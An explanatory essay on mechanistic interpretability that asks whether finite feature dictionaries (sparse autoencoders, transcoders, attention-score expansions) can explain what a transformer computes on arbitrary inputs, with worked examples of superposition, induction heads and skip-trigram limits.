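# Can a finite dictionary of features explain what a transformer computes on any input?

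## Feature dictionaries and what they are asked to explain

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Given a text, a transformer computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training sets the network's weights, often billions of them, and nobody decides what any single weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes between input and output, and by what steps.

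Much of the field's work uses a feature dictionary, a fixed, learned list of features, each of which is a direction in the network's internal activity. Researchers give each feature a meaning, such as "text about brain science" or "a type signature in program code", and describe what the network is doing at a given point in a text by naming the few features active there. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of methods the most popular way to decompose a network without supervision.

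A feature dictionary is finite, but people can type a practically unlimited number of texts into a language model, and the network carries out a different computation on each. Whether the dictionary can ever be enough depends a good deal on what one wants to use it for.

### From text to activations

A transformer replaces each token of the text with a vector, its embedding. From then on there is one vector per token position, and a stack of layers updates them all. Each layer has two parts, an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, and each part adds its output to the vector already there. If $x_{l,t}$ is the vector that enters layer $l$ at position $t$, then Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the update roughly as

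$$x^{\text{mid}}_{l,t} = x_{l,t} + \sum_h \text{attn}_{l,h}(x_{l,1},\dots,x_{l,t})$$

$$x_{l+1,t} = x^{\text{mid}}_{l,t} + \text{MLP}_l(x^{\text{mid}}_{l,t})$$

Attention moves information between positions. The sum runs over attention heads $h$, and each head takes a weighted mix of the vectors at position $t$ and earlier, transforms it, and adds the result at $t$. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, typically producing a vector about four times as long. It then sets the negative entries to zero, or applies a smoother function with a similar effect, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the layer's neurons.

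Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, so that vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel that all layers share. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position for a given input, such as the state of the residual stream or of the neurons in an MLP layer. Unlike the weights, activations change from input to input.

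*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes features from components. It describes a component as a place where computation happens, such as a neuron or an attention head, and a feature as a hypothesis about a variable that the model uses. Researchers have to find the features, since the architecture only specifies the components.

### Superposition, and why single neurons are hard to read

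Neurons in language models seem rarely to stand for just one feature each. If they did, the features would be easy to find. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in networks small enough to check. In one of their cases a tiny network had to squeeze five features through two dimensions and recover them, by the formula

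$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network packed in more of them and tolerated the overlap.

A small example shows why it matters that features are rarely active. Five vectors of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, can each represent one feature. When one feature is active at strength 1, taking the dot product with each vector gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying a ReLU removes the false readings and leaves 0.69 for the active feature, which slightly longer vectors would bring back to 1. When two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, the result for each is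 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is below zero, so the ReLU sets both to zero. The inactive feature between them gets 0.31.

High-dimensional spaces have far more room than the plane for directions that are almost at right angles. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many features this lets a layer store. Suppose a layer of $d$ neurons stores $m$ features, at most $k$ of them active at once with strengths between −1 and 1, and the next layer must read each one with a single dot product to within an error $\epsilon$. If no two directions overlap by more than $\epsilon/k$, the active features can together disturb a reading by at most $k \cdot \epsilon/k = \epsilon$. Suitably scaled random vectors overlap this little once $d$ is on the order of $k^2 \log m$, so for a fixed $k$ the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of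 neurons. Garg and colleagues also proved that with linear readings $d$ must grow almost as fast as $k^2$, however the directions are arranged, whereas a decoder free to use nonlinear methods needs only about $k \log(m/k)$ neurons. These results describe what a layer could store if its features are linear and sparse, and experiments are needed to find out what a given trained network does store.

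Superposition isn't the only reason neurons respond to several features. When Bricken and colleagues trained networks without it, the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy calculation in which four situations, A, B, C and D, are equally likely, each has its own correct next token, and a single neuron is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token correctly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The second loss is lower, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

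### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions of some unknown kind, one can try to learn the directions from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a feature dictionary by rebuilding activations from a few active features. In the version of Bricken and colleagues it approximates an activation $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a vector of length 1. The number $f_i(x)$ is the strength with which the feature is active on $x$, and $b$ is a constant offset. An encoder computes the strengths:

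$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e (x - b) + b_e)_i$$

Training adjusts the directions and the encoder together so as to make the following loss small over a large sample of activations, with $\hat{x}$ for the rebuilt vector:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second term is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the squared error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths, setting the others to zero, which fixes the number of active features in advance.

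The directions are frozen after training, so the dictionary is fixed in the sense that a new input changes only the strengths $f_i(x)$. The loss has no term for what a feature means. Researchers assign meanings later by reading the texts on which a feature is most active and by changing its strength to see how the output changes.

These dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Less than a year later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The largest dictionary is effectively smaller than its feature count suggests, since about 65%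 of its features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network, but not how an MLP layer transforms them. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a researcher who has SAE features on both sides of an MLP layer and finds, on one input, that a feature for Polish surnames before the layer helps activate a feature after it. That one input can't show whether an English surname would have done the same, or whether the later feature sometimes stays off when the Polish feature is active. The effect passes through many neurons, and which of them respond depends on everything else in the activation vector.

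A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates the layer itself. Its formulas look almost the same:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$L = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1$$

An SAE is trained to reproduce its own input, while a transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP layer's output for that input. This makes connections between features easier to state. The direct contribution of feature $i$ in one transcoder to feature $j$ in a later one, at the same position, is the strength $z_i(x)$ multiplied by the dot product of $i$'s decoder vector and $j$'s encoder vector. Only the strength changes with the input, since the dot product is a constant computed from the weights.

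A cross-layer transcoder covers all the MLP layers at once. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer $\ell'$ and can add to the output of the MLP layer there and of every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it by

$$a^{\ell'} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell'} x^{\ell'}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

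where $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the output of MLP layer $\ell$, and JumpReLU passes a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise. The loss again adds a sparsity penalty to the squared error, both summed over the layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, they trained versions with 300,000 to 30 million features, of which on the order of a hundred are active at each token position. They use them to draw attribution graphs, which show how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output on one prompt.

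### A finite list and open-ended inputs

A transformer's inputs are open-ended in two senses. The first is that there are so many of them. The number is finite, because a transformer accepts texts only up to some maximum length, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ different texts of 100 tokens, and a sample of a few billion activations covers almost none of them. The second sense, which will probably matter more, is that nobody can list beforehand what the inputs will contain. A text can introduce something that did not exist before someone wrote it, such as an invented name, a rule for a made-up game, or a variable that holds one value in the third line and another in the tenth.

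It is tempting to conclude straight away that a finite dictionary must fail. That conclusion is too quick. Take a dictionary of 1,000,000 features with exactly 100 active at a time, which is about the scale of the ones above. The number of possible active sets is

$$\binom{1{,}000{,}000}{100} \approx \frac{(10^6)^{100}}{100!} \approx 10^{442}$$

and that is for a single token position, before one allows the strengths to vary. Running out of combinations is not going to be the problem. Human languages manage something similar with far fewer words, a comparison that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, develop at some length. They separate the size of a dictionary, meaning the number of entries, from its description length, the largest number of entries that any one input requires.

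But the same count doesn't show that a dictionary succeeds either. If the dictionary lacks an entry that the description needs, the $10^{442}$ possible combinations of its other entries don't make up for it. A dictionary can also rebuild activations accurately without explaining them. If it has one entry for every data point in the sample, it rebuilds each activation perfectly with a single active feature. It then gets the best possible score on the usual measures of accuracy and sparsity, but it explains nothing because it has only copied the data. Gao and colleagues make this point in a footnote about the limiting case, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature, which they call "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

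For a new input, the copied list would have to use the nearest old entry, and in high dimensions there is rarely one close by. If activations could point anywhere in a space of 512 dimensions, getting within 10% of every vector with a single entry would take more than $10^{500}$ entries. A dictionary is informative when the same entry appears in many different combinations. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins one word, "sidewalktree", for the pair. This saves a word until a tree appears alone, when the speaker needs another word for the absence of a sidewalk.

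So the fact that a dictionary is finite doesn't show whether it can explain what a transformer computes on any input. We still need to ask what its entries are supposed to describe, which could be at least three different things.

### Three questions

A strong version of the idea that networks represent features as directions holds that every activation is a sparse combination of entries from what *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls a "large, shared feature dictionary". One measure of how close a dictionary comes to this is the share of the activations' variance it accounts for, which was at least 65% for the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because the missing part might be noise or something the network relies on. A more telling test is to put the rebuilt activations back into the network and run it. When Gao and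 colleagues did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features, its predictions dropped to the level of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The rebuilt activations evidently lacked much of what the network relies on, though a larger or better-trained dictionary might recover it.

*Do the features describe the mechanism?* Sharkey and colleagues object that dictionary methods decompose the activations that enter and leave a mechanism, while the mechanism itself is in the weights and nonlinearities. Transcoders partly meet this objection because they imitate a step of the computation, but they may reach the same result in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues note that even when they correct their replacement network to match the original exactly on a prompt, the two may work differently inside. They test for this by perturbing both and comparing the effects.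 The LessWrong post *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a small example of such a mismatch. In a toy network of logical operations whose circuit was known in advance, a cross-layer transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. It still matched the network's behaviour, and common sparsity penalties can reward this kind of replacement.

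A list of active features may not describe the structure of a particular computation. For "Ann taught Ben" and "Ben taught Ann", the list might well be the same, with two names and an act of teaching, because it doesn't record who taught whom. The dictionary could include entries for "Ann as teacher" and "Ben as pupil", but it would then need many more entries. Alternatively, the difference could lie in which features are active at which positions and which features feed into which others. In that case, someone with a dictionary that reconstructs every activation and a correct account of what each layer does would still have to work out how the features interact in each new text.

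## How one set of weights becomes a different circuit on each input

How features interact in a given text depends on two things that the network computes afresh every time: how strongly each position attends to the positions before it, and which MLP neurons are on. The attention part is easier to write down. If $x_s$ is the residual stream vector at position $s$, a single head adds to position $t$ the vector

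$$h(x)_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}(x)\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

$$A_{ts}(x) = \frac{e^{S_{ts}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{S_{tr}}}, \qquad S_{ts} = x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s$$

Training fixes the four matrices. $W_Q$ turns the vector at $t$ into a query, $W_K$ turns the vector at $s$ into a key, and the score $S_{ts}$ is their dot product (most implementations also divide it by a constant). The fraction in the second line, called a softmax, turns the scores into positive attention weights $A(x)$ that sum to 1. These weights change with the text, but the matrix $W_O W_V$, which transforms whatever the head moves, is the same on every input.

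The softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the other positions' scores as well as its own. If three positions have scores of 4, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Adding a token with a score of 6 lowers the first position's weight to 0.12, although its score is still 4. This limits how much anyone can learn from a single score.

Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment that separates the two parts. We run a transformer that has no MLP layers and record all its attention weights, then run it again using the recorded weights instead of computing them. If we ignore normalization, a rescaling step before each layer, the logits (scores for the next token) on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the only nonlinear step was choosing where to attend.

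### Writing out the network for one input

MLP layers need one more step. For a given input one can record which ReLU neurons are on and treat each neuron as a switch. Without biases and normalization, a layer then becomes

$$x^{\text{mid}}_{l,t} = x_{l,t} + \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A^{l,h}_{ts}(x)\, W_O^{l,h} W_V^{l,h}\, x_{l,s}$$

$$x_{l+1,t} = x^{\text{mid}}_{l,t} + W_{\text{out}}^{l}\, G_{l,t}(x)\, W_{\text{in}}^{l}\, x^{\text{mid}}_{l,t}$$

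where $G_{l,t}(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. With a smoother activation function, the entries of $G$ are the ratios of each neuron's output to its input.

Substituting each layer into the next and multiplying out gives one long sum. Each term is a path that starts at a token's embedding, goes through a head or a set of neurons at some layers, skips others, and ends at an output. The size of the term depends on fixed weight matrices, the attention weights along the path, and which of its neurons are on. If an attention weight on the path is close to zero, or its neurons are off, the path contributes almost nothing on this input. The graph of all these paths is the unrolled circuit for the input. The same weights appear in it once for every position, like a line of code that runs on each pass through a loop.

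Suppose a neuron adds the strength of a surname feature and subtracts the strength of a program-code feature. In a news story, the neuron is on, and surnames affect later layers through it. In a source file where the code feature is stronger, the neuron is off and that connection is gone, although the surname is still there and no weight has changed. The source file's graph alone would show no connection from surnames through this neuron.

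Elhage and colleagues introduced this kind of expansion for attention-only models, and they note that an MLP's activation function prevents the same treatment for MLP layers. Recording the switches gets around this for only one input at a time. The linear form is exact for the input that supplied the attention weights and switches, but it can fail on the next. In a network with 12 layers of 12 heads, a path can go through any one head or skip attention at each layer, which makes $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, paths before counting positions or neurons. That is too many to read, so researchers look for a few large terms, or for a description in which the fixed part is easier to see.

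### What stays the same between inputs

With SAE features on both sides of an MLP layer, the fixed part is hard to isolate. One standard measure of an earlier feature's contribution to a later one multiplies the earlier feature's strength by the derivative of the later feature with respect to the earlier one. That derivative depends on the switches in $G$, so it also changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues show that with transcoders, the contribution is the earlier feature's strength times a constant.

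Take feature $j$ of a transcoder at layer $l'$, with encoder vector $e_j$. Before the ReLU, and leaving out the bias, its value at position $t$ is $e_j \cdot x^{\text{mid}}_{l',t}$. The residual stream is a sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs, so this dot product splits into one part for each of them. The part that comes from the MLP at an earlier layer $l$ is $e_j \cdot \text{MLP}_l(x^{\text{mid}}_{l,t})$. If the transcoder at layer $l$ is a good imitation, one can replace the MLP's output with the sum of its decoder vectors $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength $z_i$:

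$$e_j \cdot \text{MLP}_l(x^{\text{mid}}_{l,t}) \approx \sum_i \underbrace{z_i(x^{\text{mid}}_{l,t})}_{\text{depends on the input}}\; \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

The value of $d_i \cdot e_j$ is the same in every text. If it is 0.5, feature $i$ contributes 2 to feature $j$ in a text where feature $i$ has strength 4, and nothing in a text where feature $i$ is off.

Connections between positions need attention, and the same argument adds one factor. The contribution of feature $i$ at position $s$ to feature $j$ at position $t$, through a head that lies between the two transcoders, is

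$$A_{ts}(x)\; z_i(x_s)\; \left(e_j \cdot W_O W_V\, d_i\right)$$

Now the input sets two numbers, the attention weight and the feature's strength, and the weights again fix the third.

The derivation assumes that feature $j$ is active, since otherwise its ReLU returns zero. Normalization also rescales the residual stream by an amount that varies with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues treat that scale as a constant, which they estimate on the prompt, and take the attention weights as given. A large fixed product only shows what would happen if feature $i$ were active. The two features may never occur together, or the product may be an interference weight, a by-product of superposition that is not part of any learned circuit.

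Even so, one can learn a good deal from the fixed part. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary shows which tokens activate the feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, the highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues ran nine blind case studies, each time choosing a feature at random and trying to work out its meaning without seeing any text. For one feature, they traced the contributions on a text known to them only by its index number. They used fixed connections to identify the contributing features, which were for semicolons, surnames, years such as 1973, and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons between citations in parentheses, then looked at the texts and found that the guess was right.

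Dunefsky and colleagues needed a particular text to find out which features contributed, but they could identify those features from the weights. Nine features is a small sample, and they chose one of the successes to describe in detail. A second test used 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", each with a different two-digit number, for which GPT-2 small has to predict a later year. Features for two-digit numbers contributed strongly, through one attention head, to the important features in one MLP layer. When the group ranked the fixed connections through that head without using any prompt, two-digit numbers came up again, although they make up only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens. One list of fixed connections therefore held across this family of inputs.

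### One rule on two prompts

An induction head shows how the fixed part can be a rule. It is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence: it finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed. Consider two prompts with invented words, and suppose for simplicity that every word is one token:

- "vostle grimp and vostle", which should continue with "grimp"
- "the old dorrin quelp saw another dorrin", which should continue with "quelp"

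The minimal mechanism, as Elhage and colleagues describe it, takes two heads in successive layers. The head in the first layer always attends to the previous position. It copies the embedding found there into a separate part of the residual stream. Let $u(w)$ be the embedding of word $w$, with length 1, and let $P$ be the matrix that moves an embedding into the separate part. After the first layer, the vector at position $s$ is

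$$x_s = u(w_s) + P\,u(w_{s-1})$$

So the vector at "grimp" now also has a tag which records that "vostle" came before it. (This is a simple case of binding, the representation of what belongs with what.)

The head in the second layer is the induction head. Its query comes from the current word, and its key comes from the tag. One way to achieve this is to set $W_Q^\top W_K = 10\,P^\top$, which gives

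$$S_{ts} = 10\; u(w_t) \cdot u(w_{s-1})$$

If the embeddings are at right angles to each other, the score is 10 where the word before position $s$ is the same as the current word, and 0 everywhere else.

In the first prompt, the current word is the "vostle" at position 4. Only position 2 has "vostle" directly before it, so its score is 10 and the other three positions score 0. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,026, the attention weight on position 2 is 22,026/22,029, or more than 0.999. The head then copies the embedding of the word at position 2, which raises the logit of "grimp". In the second prompt, the current word is at position 7, and position 4 has the matching tag. Its attention weight is 22,026/22,032, and the head copies "quelp".

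| | "vostle grimp and vostle" | "the old dorrin quelp saw another dorrin" |
|---|---|---|
| Edge through the first head | position 1 to 2, carrying "vostle" | position 3 to 4, carrying "dorrin" |
| Edge through the induction head | position 2 to 4, carrying "grimp" | position 4 to 7, carrying "quelp" |
| Rule for the score | $10\; u(w_t) \cdot u(w_{s-1})$ | $10\; u(w_t) \cdot u(w_{s-1})$ |

The important edges connect different positions and carry different words, but the rule is the same and does not depend on which words they are. It would work for any other embedding, and the embeddings do not need to be at exact right angles. If two embeddings overlap by 0.1, a false match gets a score of 1, and $e^1$ is about 2.7, compared with $e^{10}$, or about 22,026, for the true match. A real tokenizer would probably split "vostle" into pieces, so the head would have to match and copy piece by piece.

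Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in a trained two-layer model. The heads attended to the right places even in sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help. The group also checked the weights. A matrix that scores each token highest against itself should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and the matrices that the mechanism requires for matching and copying had a strong excess of them. The group calls this good evidence but not proof, because some matrices have positive eigenvalues without copying every token.

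The trained heads were more complicated than the minimal version. According to a later correction to the paper, a bug in the group's code had hidden some of the connections, and two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction did not change the basic account of matching and copying.

### Is a one-layer transformer a list of skip-trigrams?

The induction example needs two layers because the second head uses a tag that the first one wrote. With one attention layer and no MLP, every vector that a head receives is a plain token embedding, so one can compute in advance the score of every pair of tokens and the effect of every attended token on every logit. Elhage and colleagues argue that such a model amounts to a set of bigrams (which word tends to follow which) and skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram is a pattern of the form "A … B C", in which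 an earlier A makes C more or less likely to follow the current token B.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single table of this kind has 2.5 billion entries. The tables can explain some odd errors. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one table relates "keep" to the current token ("in" or "at"), another relates it to the next token ("mind" or "bay"), and no table relates all three.

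If the skip-trigram description were exact, one-layer models would be a clean case of a finite list that explains every input. Other researchers objected that it isn't exact, because of the softmax. Consider a model that only ever sees these four texts:

- "red up so yes"
- "red down so no"
- "blue up so no"
- "blue down so yes"

The model has to predict the last word. In a list of skip-trigrams, each earlier word adds its own fixed amount to the logits. So the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" must have the form

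$$D(\text{colour}, \text{direction}) = p(\text{colour}) + q(\text{direction}) + k$$

Correct predictions require $D(\text{red},\text{up})$ and $D(\text{blue},\text{down})$ to be positive, and $D(\text{red},\text{down})$ and $D(\text{blue},\text{up})$ to be negative. But both pairs have the same sum, $p(\text{red}) + p(\text{blue}) + q(\text{up}) + q(\text{down}) + 2k$, which can't be both positive and negative, so no list of skip-trigrams can do the task.

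Two attention heads in a single layer can learn to answer "yes" when a text contains "red" and "up" or "blue" and "down", and "no" when the pairs are swapped. The first head gives "blue" the highest score, "up" and "down" a middling one, and all other words a low one. Attending to "up" raises "yes", attending to "down" raises "no", and attending to "blue" has no effect on the output. This head therefore gives the right answer in texts with "red" and does nothing in texts with "blue". The second head gives "red" the highest score, so it does nothing in texts with "red", and in texts with "blue" it raises "no" from "up" and "yes" from "down". A list of word patterns could also handle this task if it allowed longer patterns, but that wouldn't solve the general problem, because the softmax makes the attention to each word depend on the scores of all the others. For any pattern length, a one-layer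 transformer with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute functions that a list of patterns of that length can't.

The objectors also argued that nobody can understand one entry in the tables without looking at the others. For example, a head might raise the probability of related nouns in news stories but do nothing in program code, because there it attends to code keywords and copies nothing from them. Its table would be full of skip-trigrams for nouns. Nobody could tell from any one of these entries that none of them has an effect in code, or judge whether that matters without knowing which texts the model will process.

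The reply was that skip-trigrams compete for attention but are still the right units. Similarly, the affinity of one protein for another is a real and useful quantity, even though a third protein with a higher affinity may block the binding. The original paper also mentions in a footnote that an attention weight depends on all the earlier tokens through the softmax.

The strict claim seems to be false. The tables and the softmax together determine every output, but the entries aren't rules that one can apply one at a time and add up. A proof built on four artificial texts doesn't show how well a list of these entries approximates a trained language model, which has to be tested empirically. A finite dictionary of features could likewise be complete but unusable without an account of how its entries interact.

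Researchers have since restated the idea in terms of features instead of tokens, which also lets it apply to deeper models. Chris Olah does this in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) starts from features already extracted before and after an attention layer, and writes a head's computation as a weighted sum over pairs of features. Each term is a rule that makes an output feature more or less likely when feature b appears somewhere after feature a.

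### Explaining where a head attends

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed at their values on the prompt. This keeps the graph linear, but it leaves out why the weights have those values, which may be what one wants to know. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, so the model evidently attended to that word and copied it. The graph doesn't show why the model attended there and not to some other word.

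To fill this gap, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, expand the score itself. They train SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and replace both vectors in the score with their features. With $f_i$ for the strengths and $d_i$ for the directions,

$$S_{ts} = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_t)\, f_j(x_s)\; \left(d_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_j\right) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

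The error is the part of each vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Each term of the main sum is again a product of feature strengths, which depend on the input, and a number fixed by the weights. Here each term involves a pair of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. If 100 features are active at each position, including the bias and the error gives $102^2$, or 10,404, terms for one head and one pair of positions. Researchers sort these terms by size and examine the largest. Kamath and colleagues also compute how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. This shows which heads' scores are worth expanding.

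For "Aunt Sally", the heads that carried "Sally" to the end of the prompt responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had put this information on "Sally" through an interaction between first-name features on that word and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the word before. To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the features for names of aunts and uncles on "Sally", but only in the attention scores of the heads involved. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

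This is a less abstract form of the induction rule. In the invented-word example, the head compares embeddings and ignores what the words mean. In Haiku, much of the matching on this prompt goes through features specific to relatives and names. A longer version of the prompt, with "Aunt Mary Sue", shows both kinds of matching in the same heads. The final "Mary" interacts with a feature for the token after "Mary", and the features for names of aunts and uncles interact separately with each other. So matching tokens regardless of meaning is probably only part of why the model repeats a name.

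Another of their cases shows how attention can select between circuits. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases a strong edge runs from fairly similar features on the word "banana", but different heads carry it. One set of heads has high scores when the colour fits the object, and what it carries turns into features for plausible properties. Another set has high scores when the colour doesn't fit, and what it carries turns into features for discordant statements. When Kamath and colleagues added a "red" feature and reduced a "yellow" one in the scores of these heads only, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to tell correct sums from incorrect ones, and with "18+5=23" they responded to a feature for numbers five apart. This suggests that the heads check for agreement fairly generally, though the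 group says more work is needed to find out what kinds of properties the check covers.

Expanding the score does not fully explain the attention weight, because of the softmax. Explaining why a head attended to one position may require knowing why it did not attend to the others. The expansion provides the scores at all positions, including the negative terms, but Kamath and colleagues have to look for the important inhibitory effects by hand. They also leave out the role of position. If a text mentions several aunts, the model ought to prefer the nearest matching title, and in many current models information about distance enters the score without being in the residual stream. Because the method uses SAEs instead of transcoders, the connections through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand.

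The method also leaves some of the computation unexplained. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, it showed that the relevant heads attend to the option with a "correct answer" feature. The group could not determine how the model had worked out which answer was correct, because much of the input to that feature came from the SAEs' errors.

It's also unclear whether a head is the right unit. In the "Aunt Sally" test, Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads, and they suspect that later heads compensate when one stops attending. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a kind of transcoder for attention layers in which each feature can use a mixture of heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This suggests that computations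 are spread across heads, somewhat as features are spread across neurons in superposition.

The same group tried to learn a dictionary of matched query and key features directly from the attention scores. About a thousand features for various kinds of induction accounted for nearly all of what the dictionary captured, and adding more features did not improve the fit, which remained poor. Jermyn and colleagues suspect the fit was poor because each feature had only one query direction and one key direction, and they moved on to features with several directions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* also looks for small subspaces rather than single directions, and finds some in language models that match categories of meaning and others that match bindings.

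These explanations of attention all start from what a head does on particular texts. Kamath and colleagues name each head after its role on the prompt they are studying, but they do not expect it to have only that role elsewhere. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a tool for looking at one head across the whole range of texts a model processes.

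## The view that a large enough dictionary suffices

In the methods described so far, the weights fix how strongly one feature can affect another, and the input determines which features are active. The features and their fixed connections resemble a network with far more units than the transformer has neurons, nearly all of them inactive at any moment. Some researchers think that a trained network approximates a larger, sparser network of this kind, in which each unit stands for one thing, and that superposition is how the larger network fits into the smaller one. *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed this idea in 2022, and Bricken and colleagues describe it as a kind of "noisy simulation".

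Let $a$ be the strengths of the $M$ features in one layer of the imagined network, and $x$ the activation vector of the real layer, which has only $n$ neurons. If $a'$ holds the strengths in the next layer, the view amounts to

$$x \approx D\,a, \qquad a' \approx \text{ReLU}(W a + c)$$

The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $W$ contains the connections from one layer's features to the next. (Connections through attention need further matrices.) $D$ and $W$ are the same for every input. If the dictionary were large enough, someone who had $D$ and $W$ and knew what each feature meant could explain what the model does with any text by seeing which features are active and following the connections.

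Its proponents usually state the view more cautiously. Bricken and colleagues are agnostic about whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that features are the basic units of computation, as cells are the basic units of organisms. But they warn against taking the comparison too literally, because the notion of a feature is still fuzzy.

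### From toy networks to millions of features

*Toy Models of Superposition* suggested finding features by training networks without superposition, learning a dictionary for a network with superposition, or combining the two. Bricken and colleagues tried all three. Networks without superposition still had polysemantic neurons, and standard dictionary-learning methods overfitted. The group also worried that a very powerful method might find features that the network itself can't extract. Recovering a long sparse vector from a short one is a hard computational problem in general, and a transformer layer certainly doesn't solve it exactly. The group chose sparse autoencoders in 2023 partly because they have much the same structure as an MLP layer, so the network can plausibly extract the same features as the autoencoder.

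Larger dictionaries had more specific features. The dictionary with 512 features had a single feature for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that decode into ordinary text, a distinction nobody had been looking for. The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

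Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They conjecture that there is an idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be any size, and that smaller dictionaries summarize this set. The catalogue view needs something like this conjecture, because otherwise the features in a dictionary might just reflect the size someone chose for it.

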